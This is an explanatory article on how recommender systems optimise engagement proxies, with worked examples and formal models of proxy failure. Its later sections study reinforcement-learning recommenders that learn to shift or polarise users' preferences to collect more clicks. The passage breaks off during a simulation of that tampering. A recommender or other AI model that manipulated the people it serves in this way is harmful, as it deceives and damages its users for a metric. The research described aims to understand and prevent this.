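# Learned objectives in recommender systems: how optimising a proxy shapes what people are shown

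## How a recommender turns a goal into a ranking

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user of a service. Recommender systems arrange the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn and X, and pick products in online shops and stories on news sites. The companies that run them may want users to find their time well spent, or to keep coming back. Neither goal is easy to measure when the software has to choose a post. So engineers pick a proxy, a quantity they can measure, such as clicks or viewing time, and build the system to optimise that.

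The earliest recommenders asked people directly what they liked. In the mid-1990s, GroupLens helped readers sort through the many posts on the discussion network Usenet. It asked people to rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix also began with star ratings. But most people would not rate everything they read or watched. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff, traces how designers turned to recorded behaviour instead, first clicks and purchases, and later comments and watch time. The field calls this behaviour engagement. A rating is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked, while a click is evidence of a revealed preference, which is what an observer infers the person wants from what they do. Large platforms now rely mostly on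 behaviour, along with some survey answers.

Social networks started with a simpler method, the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* explains that companies moved away from it because the number of posts outgrew the time people had to read them, and accounts that posted constantly crowded out the rest. Hand-written rules (show Nicole the latest post from Dia, whose posts she likes most) rely on the programmer's guesses about readers and become harder to maintain as they accumulate. Every major platform now uses machine learning to choose what to show.

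### One request, from the pool to the screen

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the common design of recommenders, using company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation removes prohibited items, candidate generation cuts what remains to roughly 500, a ranking model scores those, and a last step adjusts the mix. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) details the system behind the Instagram page where people discover new posts.

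When someone opens Instagram's Explore page, billions of items are eligible and the page has to load at once, so the system first retrieves a few thousand candidates with methods that need little computation. One method uses a pair of neural networks, the "two towers". One network turns Instagram's data about the user into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a post. Training moves the two embeddings closer together when the user engages with the post. Because the networks work separately, Instagram can compute the posts' embeddings ahead of time, once a day. When the user arrives, it computes only the user's embedding and looks up posts with nearby embeddings. However, the towers cannot use facts about the user and post together, such as how often this user has liked this author's pictures, and Meta says such facts are usually the most informative.

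A lightweight ranking model then narrows down the candidates. Engineers train it on whether the slower, heavier model later in the pipeline would place a post among its top results, not on users' reactions. The heavy model takes the best 100 posts and predicts, for each, the probability that this user will click, like, ask to see less of that kind of thing, and so on. A formula combines the predictions into one score, and the system sorts the posts by it. A final pass removes or lowers posts that other models flag as potentially harmful, and breaks up runs of posts by the same author.

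Then the user scrolls, and the app logs what she does. These logs become training examples for the Explore models, which Meta can retrain every hour. This creates a feedback loop, because the next version learns from reactions to posts that the last version selected. A post that was never shown produces no reaction to learn from. These missing reactions affect analysts too. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a summary of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) warn that one cannot simply infer the relation between an item's quality and its engagement from the items that users happened to see.

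### The score

In its general form the formula is a weighted sum over the actions a user might take:

score = (weight of action 1 × predicted probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × predicted probability of action 2) + …

Each probability is the model's estimate that this user will take that action on this item if shown it. Each weight reflects how much the company counts the action, and is negative for signs of disapproval. Explore's score adds terms for actions such as clicks and likes, and subtracts one for "see less". LinkedIn's feed, according to *From Features to Transformers* (2025), has combined predicted likes, comments, shares, votes, clicks and long pauses in the same linear way, and X describes a similar final score alongside its published code. Facebook's Feed uses more than 100 prediction models by Meta's count, one of which estimates how many further comments a post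 will attract if the user shares it. Thorburn and colleagues found this structure in every major news and social media recommender with public documentation. They add that no real platform ranks by engagement alone, because the sum also includes terms that lower the scores of, for example, items likely to be low-quality news.

An invented example shows how much hangs on the weights. Post A is a holiday photograph and post B a complaint about parking.

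| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

With equal weights, the photograph scores much higher than the complaint. When a reply counts for ten likes, the complaint scores more than twice as high as the photograph. The order flips at a reply weight of 3.2. The learned predictor and the user are the same in both columns. The probability of a reply doesn't distinguish thanks from insults, so a company that raises the reply weight to encourage conversation also encourages quarrels, unless another term in the formula separates the two.

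*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes a simulation modelled on X in which only the rule for merging the ranker's predictions of replies, retweets, likes and quotes varies. The simulation assumes that a post's reach is proportional to its score relative to the median post, up to 50,000 exposures. On a phone, where the first few positions matter most, a narrow lead in score could increase reach by much more.

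### What people set and what training sets

The predictor is the learned part of the recommender. Its numerical parameters map facts about a user and a post to a probability. Brookings puts the number of parameters in the model behind Facebook's news feed at 12 trillion, and concludes that nobody can work out the model's behaviour by inspecting them.

People decide most of what surrounds the predictor, starting with the labels it trains on. LinkedIn's model has an aggregate label, "Contribution", which is 1 if a member likes, comments or shares. Somebody chose to treat those actions as the same event for this purpose, and somebody also has to decide how long a pause must last to count as long.

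Engineers can set the weights by hand. But Explore has hundreds of adjustable settings, and Meta also tunes them by Bayesian optimisation, a search procedure that tries settings on live traffic and uses the results to choose what to try next. With this method, engineers specify a goal metric and limits on how far other metrics may fall, instead of deciding directly that, for example, a reply is worth ten likes. The search then finds the weights, which sometimes takes more than a month.

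Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, reviewed how companies have changed recommenders to serve values such as accuracy or well-being. They found that designers intervene at three points. During training, designers can add an objective. When deciding what to launch, they can favour new versions that improve a chosen measure. When serving the feed, they can remove or reorder items directly. Launch decisions get the least public attention, although they determine which model people use.

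### Prediction, bandits and reinforcement learning

The probabilities described so far come from supervised prediction. Each logged display of a post is an example, with facts about the user and post as input and the user's response as the label. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a penalty for wrong forecasts. A common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so a forecast of 0.10 for a like gives a penalty of 2.30 if the user likes the post and 0.11 if not. If the model gives the same forecast to many posts and one in ten is liked, the average penalty is lowest when that forecast is 0.10. Training does not reward the model for getting more likes, and a model that correctly forecasts 0.02 gets a lower average penalty than one that wrongly forecasts 0.10. The push towards engagement comes afterwards, when the system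 sorts posts by score.

A system that always shows the item it currently rates highest learns little about the alternatives. Bandit algorithms, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", therefore use some displays to explore. The simplest kind shows the item with the best estimate nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. Better ones explore where the estimates are most uncertain, and contextual bandits also take account of who the user is. The reward is the user's immediate response. In the standard set-up, what the system shows now has no effect on the next user or on the same user tomorrow. Such a system is myopic because its horizon, the distance ahead over which it counts reward, is a single step.

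Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. It trains a policy, a rule that maps what the system knows about a user to what it shows, to maximise a sum of rewards over time: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the next one, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In an invented example, one video brings five minutes of viewing and a 0.5 chance that the viewer returns tomorrow, while another brings four minutes and a 0.8 chance. A myopic system picks the first. If a return visit is worth ten minutes and γ is 0.9, the totals are 9.5 and 11.2, so a policy that maximises the sum picks the second. This may be an improvement, but the same sum would also favour a video that altered the viewer's tastes so that tomorrow's session ran longer, whether or not the viewer was better off. A change in what a person wants, caused by what the system showed them,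 is a preference shift. The reward need not be viewing time. Partnership on AI suggests that a paid panel answering one question a day could supply enough data to train a policy on survey answers.

### A/B testing as a second optimiser

A/B testing also shapes the ranking, but more slowly. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of the system or a new one and compares a metric between the groups. If the new version does better, it usually ships. Over many rounds, this process selects among whole systems, and any property that raises the metric tends to survive, even if nobody designed or noticed it. A company that ships only what improves retention can therefore end up with a feed suited to long-run retention, even if every predictor in it forecasts only the next click.

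Testing versions of a recommender against each other yields information slowly. *Optimizing things*, an essay on recommender metrics, estimates that two weeks of testing yield roughly one bit of information, which is which version won. A predictor can learn from every reaction logged in the same two weeks.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can be said to maximise something. The ranking formula may include predicted clicks. The company may decide whether to launch a change by measuring its effect on clicks or views over one to two weeks. It may judge a team over six to twelve months by the difference between ordinary users and a holdout group that did not receive the team's new features. The company as a whole may aim to increase daily active users or revenue. A claim that a platform "optimises for engagement" can be true at one level and false at another,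 which explains some of the misunderstandings between companies and critics.

The levels can also conflict. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer of the quality terms that push down clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were more active on most metrics and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but Cunningham and colleagues report that after two years they were less active than everyone else. A two-week launch test might well have led Facebook to choose the version that was worse for its business.

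In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg, a data scientist at the music service Spotify, describes the same problem there. Long-term retention is often the goal, but it takes months to measure, so teams watch quicker signals such as how many songs people like. A team might then enlarge or animate the like button. He says he has seen such changes lift a proxy by 20% while the long-term metric barely moved. He gives no data from the experiments, and the post promotes Spotify's testing product, so this is only an informed insider's testimony.

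This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it. Likes tracked retention because people liked songs they meant to hear again. A pulsing button gets people to like songs without that intention. Schultzberg notes that pursuing likes does work if a change affects retention entirely through likes. Companies can seldom verify that this holds, or that it continues to hold once someone's library has hundreds of liked songs.

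### Three gaps

"The algorithm optimises the wrong thing" can mean three different complaints, and evidence for one often gets passed off as evidence for another.

The user's goal and the company's may differ. Someone may want twenty minutes of amusement and then sleep, while a company that sells advertising earns more if they stay for an hour. Descriptions of the ranking score differ on whose goal it serves. Meta calls Explore's formula an approximation of the value each item brings to a user. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a one-page primer from a research centre, describes the whole process as finding the items "most advantageous to a platform's goals". Stray and colleagues would add society's goals, which can differ from both the user's and the company's.

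A second gap lies between the company's goal and its metric, and it can remain even when the company means well. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) assume a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The same inference would have been fine for salad, but the host cannot tell the two cases apart from behaviour alone. People act on impulse against their own considered preferences, so a platform that infers what they want from what they do can make them worse off while trying to please them.

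Asking users what interests them helps a recommender up to a point. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a survey that asked viewers of short videos how well a video matched their interests. When the company's earlier rules of thumb marked a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers was right 63.2% of the time, and its output now feeds into the ranking formula. These are Meta's own figures, and more than a third of the model's matches were still wrong. Surveys also have faults. Few people answer them, those who do may be unusual, and the wording affects the results. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise found that "worth your time" set such a low bar that it barely separated good posts from very good ones.

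Even a perfect metric would leave a gap between the metric and what the trained system does. One platform at that workshop said its predictions of survey answers typically correlate at about 0.2 with the real answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Several platforms found that how well the same model worked varied by subject, for example between cats and politics. *Optimizing things* describes a simpler case, in which a new film recommender predicts star ratings more accurately than its predecessor, but usage falls after it goes live.

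Each gap needs its own remedy. When YouTube began using watch time as well as clicks in 2012, it changed a metric. That change alone didn't affect what the company wanted from its viewers or how accurately its models could predict their behaviour.

### What "learned objective" means

Nothing in the pipeline above requires the software to have aims of its own, although the phrase "learned objective" may suggest it. Engineers train the predictor for accuracy, as Thorburn and colleagues note, and it returns 0.03 for a reply to post B whatever weight a reply carries. The weight is a number in a configuration file, and the sorting step puts larger scores first. Together they produce a feed that promotes replies, and treating the feed as if it wanted replies helps predict what it will show. This does not show that any part of the system represents replies as a goal, or would look for other ways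 of getting them if engineers removed the term from the formula.

Reinforcement learning is closer to pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense, since a policy trained over a long horizon may show an item that is less likely to be clicked today if it makes a visit tomorrow more likely. But the reward is part of the training procedure, which strengthens choices that came before high reward. The feed alone is not enough to tell whether the finished policy contains anything like an internal goal. This question is simpler for the weighted-sum systems that most platforms describe. If an engineer sets the reply weight back from 10 to 1, the photograph returns to the top at the next request.

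## Formal models of the gap between a proxy and its goal

A formal model reduces a recommender to a few equations, so a reader can see which assumption makes the proxy fail and what happens without it. The models below assume that each user's tastes stay fixed. They can show how a gap between proxy and goal arises, but measuring the gap on a real platform requires data.

### Selection on a noisy measure

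Suppose each item has a quality Q, its worth to the user, and the platform sees only a proxy score M = Q + D. D is noise unrelated to quality, such as the luck of appearing when many people were online. Let both follow normal distributions with mean 0, Q with variance 1 and D with variance 4. Quality accounts for one fifth of the variance in scores, and on average for one fifth of any given score. An item that scores 5 therefore has an expected quality of 5 × 1/(1 + 4) = 1 and an expected noise of 4.

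A platform that treated this score as the item's true quality would overestimate that quality fivefold. Its users would still gain, because a random item has an expected quality of 0, and with normal noise stricter selection keeps helping. This changes when the noise is heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more common than under a normal distribution. Clicks may behave this way if a post occasionally goes viral for reasons unrelated to its quality. The table compares normal noise with heavy-tailed noise from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, both with a variance of 4.

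| Score M | Expected quality, normal noise | Expected quality, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.20 |

With normal noise, a score of 20 is almost certainly due partly to high quality, because luck alone would take a draw ten standard deviations from the mean. With heavy-tailed noise, one extreme draw can explain the whole score, and such draws are much more common than items of exceptional quality. Expected quality then peaks at about 0.9 for scores between 3 and 4, and is roughly 4/M at high scores. A recommender that picks a few hundred posts from billions may well be selecting posts with such high scores.

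Even if the noise has the heavier tail, the user does no worse on average than with a random item. If quality has the heavier tail, the highest scores belong mostly to excellent items. A designer cannot tell from the scores alone which case applies. Both calculations assume that the noise is independent of quality. Selecting the top scorers can push average quality below that of a random pick only if whatever raises the score also lowers quality.

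### What the proxy leaves out

A limited budget can create that link. Say a creator has 10 hours to make a video and spends h hours on the hook (the title, thumbnail and opening seconds) and the remaining a hours on accuracy. The video's value to the viewer is √h + √a, so each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before. The platform's proxy for that value is √h.

| Hours on the hook | Proxy | Value to the viewer |
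|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

More time on the hook helps the viewer at first, because few people finish an accurate video with a dull opening. Beyond h = 5 it makes her worse off, and at h = 8 she is only as well off as she was at h = 2. The tenth hour on the hook adds 0.16 to the proxy and removes the last hour of fact-checking, which was worth 1.

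In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a resource constraint limits how much she can have of them all at once. She gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The machine increases the proxy's value step by step, as far as the constraint allows.

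Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. This happens even if the machine has no information about the omitted attribute. In the example, accuracy falls to zero simply because it takes up hours that the hook could use.

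Hitting the minimum may not matter much if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which it is very harmful. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or undesirable. This can happen because of diminishing returns or because each attribute becomes progressively harder to increase. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, completely optimising an incomplete proxy leaves utility below any chosen level if the minimum is low enough, whichever optimisation algorithm is used.

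The paper applies the model to a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designer includes only the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. Starting from a chronological or random feed with plenty of diversity and well-being, utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point as the system optimises the proxy. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy. The size of the fall depends on how low the attributes can go. If none can go below zero, maximising the proxy gives a total utility of 14.1, compared with 20 when all four attributes are equal. This loss is substantial but far smaller than the unlimited loss in the theorem, which requires attributes that can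 keep getting worse.

The result depends on the attributes competing for a shared resource and having diminishing returns. If the video were worth h + a, every division of the 10 hours would be worth 10 and the proxy would do no harm. The proxy would also do no harm if the creator had separate budgets for hooks and fact-checking. Even when all the assumptions hold, the early steps of optimisation can help, as they did up to h = 5.

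One remedy is therefore to stop optimising early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation power when an objective is misspecified. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two other remedies. If the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy tracks utility exactly, although nobody knows how to do that when the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. Alternatively, the designer can keep revising the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided the machine never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react. A platform that retunes its ranking weights every few months does something similar. But the guarantee also requires the designer to know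 which attributes currently matter most, and community well-being was left out of the proxy because it was hard to measure.

### Sessions that run too long

A platform can also go wrong without deliberately leaving anything out. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a host who refills the crisps. Their model gives each user two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and moves to the next item whenever the current one holds its attention. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. System 2 decides whether to open the app, but during a session it decides whether to continue only when system 1 has lost interest.

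Three numbers describe the content. The value v is the average benefit system 2 gets from an item it still wants. The span q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants more. The moreishness p is the probability that an item grips system 1. A fourth number, W, is the benefit the user could have got from spending the time one item takes on something else.

A session then has two phases. In the first, the user watches what she wants, on average 1/(1 − q) items, and gains v − W from each. In the second, she has had enough but system 1 carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

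expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first expression is negative, system 2 chooses not to use the platform, and both utility and session length are zero. The platform observes session length but not utility. The following cases, with v = 3 and W = 1, show why it is difficult to infer utility from session length.

| Content | Span q | Moreishness p | Items per session | Utility per session |
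|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| More gripping | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Both changes triple session length in an A/B test, but one triples the user's benefit and the other eliminates it. Engagement peaks at six items when moreishness, p, is 0.8, and at that point the user gets no benefit. If the platform pushes p any higher, she quits altogether and engagement drops to zero, so the metric can rise steadily until she suddenly leaves.

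Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping videos are often better. When value rises with p, utility can rise before it falls, though the user still gets zero utility at the point that maximises engagement. Engagement can also be misleading when p is zero. For example, a tutorial that spreads a short answer over several parts has a longer span and a lower value than a concise one. With q = 0.75 and v = 1.5, the session averages four items, twice as many as at the starting point, and gives a utility of 2, which is half as much.

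Maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad. Suppose that moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.05, that value per item, v, stays within 0.05 of 3, and that the best feed for the user averages two items per session. Under their bound, maximising engagement then loses at most 0.36 out of a utility of about 4.

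A platform cannot tell from behaviour within sessions whether people stay because they value the content or because they find it hard to stop, but other data can help. Surveys of real feeds have found that engagement and stated preference diverge, and under the model even a small number of survey answers could be useful. The platform could ask people how long they meant to stay. In the model, the gap between intended and actual session length is p/(1 − p), which directly measures moreishness. The platform could also plot satisfaction against session length. If satisfaction first rises and then falls, the content probably has high value and high moreishness. Longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest that some users have decided the app isn't worth opening. If many people leave as soon as a break reminder appears, system 1 was probably keeping them there.

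The result depends on the split between the two systems. Because system 2 decides whether to open the app, the harm is limited, and on average no user in the basic model ends up worse off than if the app did not exist. This protection does not extend to someone who opens the app out of habit, or who follows a link in a friend's message and gets stuck. The paper discusses the case of the friend's link, but its formulas do not cover it.

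### Counting choices without their intensity

A gap can also open when users are entirely consistent. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick what they like best. Engagement is still a misleading proxy in this model because it counts choices without measuring how much each one was worth to the user.

At each visit the platform shows two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items have a base value of 1 for everyone. A fraction p of users (p no longer means moreishness) have a base value of (1 − p)/p for niche items, and the rest have −1, so the average across the population is zero. The appeal of individual items also varies randomly, so people sometimes choose against their general taste.

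Suppose p = 0.01, so one user in a hundred values a niche item at 99. When the platform shows two popular items, a user takes one of them 84% of the time. Replacing one with a niche item lowers this to 76% for most users and raises it to almost 100% for the user who values that item. Her engagement can rise by at most 16 percentage points, because a visit counts as either engaged or not, but her utility rises by about 97. Averaged over all users, her gain is less than 0.2 percentage points of engagement but almost one unit of utility, compared with the 1.86 units per visit that an all-popular feed provides.

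If niche lovers are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item, so the platform never learns who would have loved them. A proposed alternative shows everyone one item of each kind at first, then returns to popular items for anyone whose choices make a taste for niche items look less likely than it did at the outset. When p is tiny, passing over a single niche item is enough to trigger that return, and 91% of the majority do so on their first visit. As p approaches zero, a platform that counts only the present visit loses 10.6% of engagement under this policy, while average utility rises by 29.3%. For a platform that gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, the loss is 0.12% and the gain is 53.4%.

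However, this gain goes to a vanishing share of users, and the model assumes that their enjoyment increases as they become rarer. Almost everyone else gets a slightly worse first visit and nothing in return. The 53% therefore depends on letting one person's utility of 99 outweigh small losses for 99 others. With smoother distributions of niche utility that the platform did not know in advance, the conflict appeared only when few enough people enjoyed niche items.

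Whether a platform that optimises only for engagement would search for niche lovers depends on how rare they are and how far ahead the platform looks. With a weight of 0.99 on the next visit, the model's formulas imply that it would search once niche lovers exceed about 0.6% of users, because the search then gains more engagement than it loses. Above that share, a longer horizon would close much of the gap without any better measure of utility.

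### Creators who respond to the ranking

Besbes and colleagues treat the available content as fixed. On most platforms, however, people make posts partly to be recommended, so they change what they post when the ranking changes. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model this as a game. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality, which users like, and in gaming tricks such as clickbait, which they dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less investment. The platform shows each user the item with the highest engagement score among those the user would rather watch than leave the platform.

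In a small example of the game, two creators compete for a prize of 1, which goes to whoever the platform shows. The viewer's payoff is 1 plus the item's quality minus its trickery. Each unit of quality reduces the creator's payoff by 1, while trickery doesn't reduce it. The engagement score is quality plus trickery. In equilibrium, where neither creator can do better by changing strategy alone, the averages are as follows.

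| The platform ranks by | Quality of the item shown | Benefit to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 0 |
| Chance | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Ranking by engagement leads creators to produce as much quality as ranking by quality does. But each creator also adds tricks until the viewer is about to leave, and the tricks cancel out the value of the quality. Random ranking gives creators no reason to invest in quality or tricks, yet it leaves the viewer better off than ranking by engagement. The paper proves that this result holds whenever all users have the same tolerance for tricks and get some value from content made without effort.

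Quality and trickery also rise together, since a creator who wants a more sensational headline has to offer more substance to keep the viewer from leaving. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data on tweets shown to 1,730 people, using the author's anger as a stand-in for trickery and the number of likes as a stand-in for quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The data give the theory little support, because likes are a form of engagement and angry tweets may simply attract more of them.

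The paper finds that when tricks take more effort, the average quality that users see falls, because creators spend effort on tricks that could have gone into quality. The authors infer that publishing the ranking formula, which makes gaming easier, may improve quality. The small case shows the same effect, but it also shows that a policy that improves the quality of what people see could still leave them worse off. When tricks go from taking no effort to taking half as much as quality, average quality falls from 0.67 to 0.14, but the viewer's benefit rises from 0 to 0.08 because creators use fewer tricks.

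A company interested only in engagement can also get more of it by ranking for quality than by ranking for engagement, but only if its users differ. This can happen when users vary widely in how many tricks they tolerate, because each creator then aims at one narrow group, expects a small audience and invests little.

These results depend on creators adjusting what they make. For a fixed set of posts, ranking by engagement maximises engagement by definition. How engagement ranking compares with random ranking also depends on the users. If effortless content is worthless to them, both rankings give them zero benefit. With two groups of fairly similar tolerance, engagement ranking can do better than random ranking, since competition for both groups leaves some of the benefit with users. The model also assumes that users can judge an item before they watch it, whereas clickbait usually works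 because they cannot.

### Inferring value from several signals

If no single action is a good proxy, a combination of several might be. Platforms' weighted sums are one such combination. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) borrows a method from the social sciences, where researchers infer something they cannot observe, such as political ideology, from several things they can observe. It treats value as a hidden yes-or-no variable, V, and estimates the probability that a user values an item given everything she did with it. The platform can then rank items by that probability.

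To give V a meaning, the designer picks an anchor, one action whose relation to value seems clear. On Twitter, where the method was applied to millions of users, the anchor was the "See less often" button, on the assumption that people do not value tweets on which they press it. An invented example shows how an anchor gives meaning to other actions. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the tweets they don't value and never on those they do. If they press it on 1% of the tweets they reply to, then they don't value half of those tweets. If they press it on 0.2% of the tweets they retweet, they don't value a tenth of them. So a retweet is stronger evidence of value than a reply. The Twitter model learned this ordering from the data, with clicks weaker than either. It can also learn that two actions together mean something different from the sum of their separate meanings, which a weighted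 sum cannot capture.

The method makes three assumptions about the anchor. It must carry information about value regardless of the user's other actions. It must come after those actions and not influence them. And once someone has pressed the button, the actions that led up to it must add no information about value.

These are not enough to supply the 2%, because nobody can observe how often people press the button on tweets they do not value. Milli and colleagues estimate the missing quantities by comparing recommendations made at random with recommendations chosen by an algorithm. They assume the algorithm's picks were more valuable, by an amount the designer specifies. They call this a heuristic and warn that it can fail if the old algorithm was trained to get clicks. Its picks will then draw more clicks whether or not they are more valuable, and the new model will wrongly count those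 clicks as evidence of value, so the new measure can reproduce the proxy it was meant to replace.

The earlier models suggest other cases where the method would struggle. Someone in the second phase of Kleinberg and colleagues' session keeps watching and may never press "See less often", so the anchor would barely reflect the time she wastes. Besbes and colleagues point out that the method estimates whether a user values an item, not how much, so it would treat the niche lover's 99 the same as anyone else's mild approval. Creators would also adapt to the new score as they did to the old one, and the anchor would discourage only tricks that annoy people enough to press the button.

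## Models and simulations of systems that change their users

Models with fixed tastes leave out the possibility that worries the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that algorithms change what users like. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about controlling AI, Russell discusses social media algorithms that maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what they are shown. In a passage that Murray quotes in *Algorithms That Change Us*, he writes that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so a system that made its users more extreme could collect more clicks. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* calls this claim bold and surprising and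 asks what supports it.

Several conditions must all hold for a recommender system to learn to change people's tastes in order to get more clicks. What the system shows must change what people want, and some of the tastes it can produce must lead to more clicks than others. Training must credit today's choice with clicks that arrive later, and must have enough data to detect the connection. The later clicks must also outweigh any clicks the system loses at the start.

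Making a user more predictable does not by itself get a recommender system more clicks. A user who clicks on half of the posts she sees about politics and half of those about sport gives the system 0.5 clicks per post, whichever it shows. If her click rates change to 0.9 for politics and 0.1 for sport, their average is still 0.5, but the system can now get 0.9 by showing her only politics. If both rates fall to 0.1, she is very predictable, but the system gets only 0.1 clicks per post. The system benefits when she has a strong interest in something the platform can supply, which could as easily be gardening as extreme politics. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes may bring more engagement. The platform may have more content that satisfies them, or people with strong tastes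 may engage more than people with mild ones.

### Two videos and a horizon

In an invented example, a mild video earns 6 minutes of viewing every day, while a provocative one earns 4 minutes today but changes the viewer so that every later day earns 9. A recommender that maximises today's viewing time would choose the mild video, but one that maximises the total over two or more days would choose the provocative one, which earns 13 minutes over two days compared with 12.

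| Days counted | Mild video | Provocative video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 18 | 22 |
| 14 | 84 | 121 |

A system that counts only today's minutes picks the mild video. Over three days, the provocative one wins by 22 minutes to 18. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ, the mild video is worth 6/(1 − γ) and the provocative one 4 + 9γ/(1 − γ). The provocative video wins when 4(1 − γ) + 9γ > 6, or γ > 0.4.

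This threshold depends on how strong and lasting the change is. If the video raises viewing only on the following day, γ must exceed 0.67. If the change is permanent but affects only one viewer in ten, γ must exceed 0.87. A small effect on a few people can therefore still make the video worth showing, but only for a system that gives later days a lot of weight.

The change isn't necessarily bad for the viewer. A dry first lesson that leaves someone with a lasting interest in chemistry could produce the same numbers as the provocative video.

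The example also shows why a feed is poor evidence of what the recommender's training rewarded. If the provocative video got 7 minutes today instead of 4, a one-day system would pick it too, and the viewer would change in the same way. A platform may be full of extreme posts because its recommendation policy exploits their effect on users' tastes, or because users already tend to click on them.

### A policy that polarises first and collects later

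*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines a policy as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. A policy that shows extreme posts only because they get immediate clicks would do the same in both worlds, so it doesn't meet the definition.

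One argument that reinforcement learning can teach a recommender to change its users' opinions starts from a causal diagram. A recommendation affects the user's opinions, which the system never observes directly. Those opinions affect what the user clicks next, and the system is rewarded for clicks. Training that maximises long-run reward can therefore reinforce recommendations that work by changing opinions. This makes tampering with users' opinions possible, but a particular system may not learn to do it.

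Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that uses a standard algorithm to show a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation has five kinds of user, who differ in how likely they are to click on posts from each source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 probability of clicking on either of the other kinds. When the recommender shows left-wing or right-wing users a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

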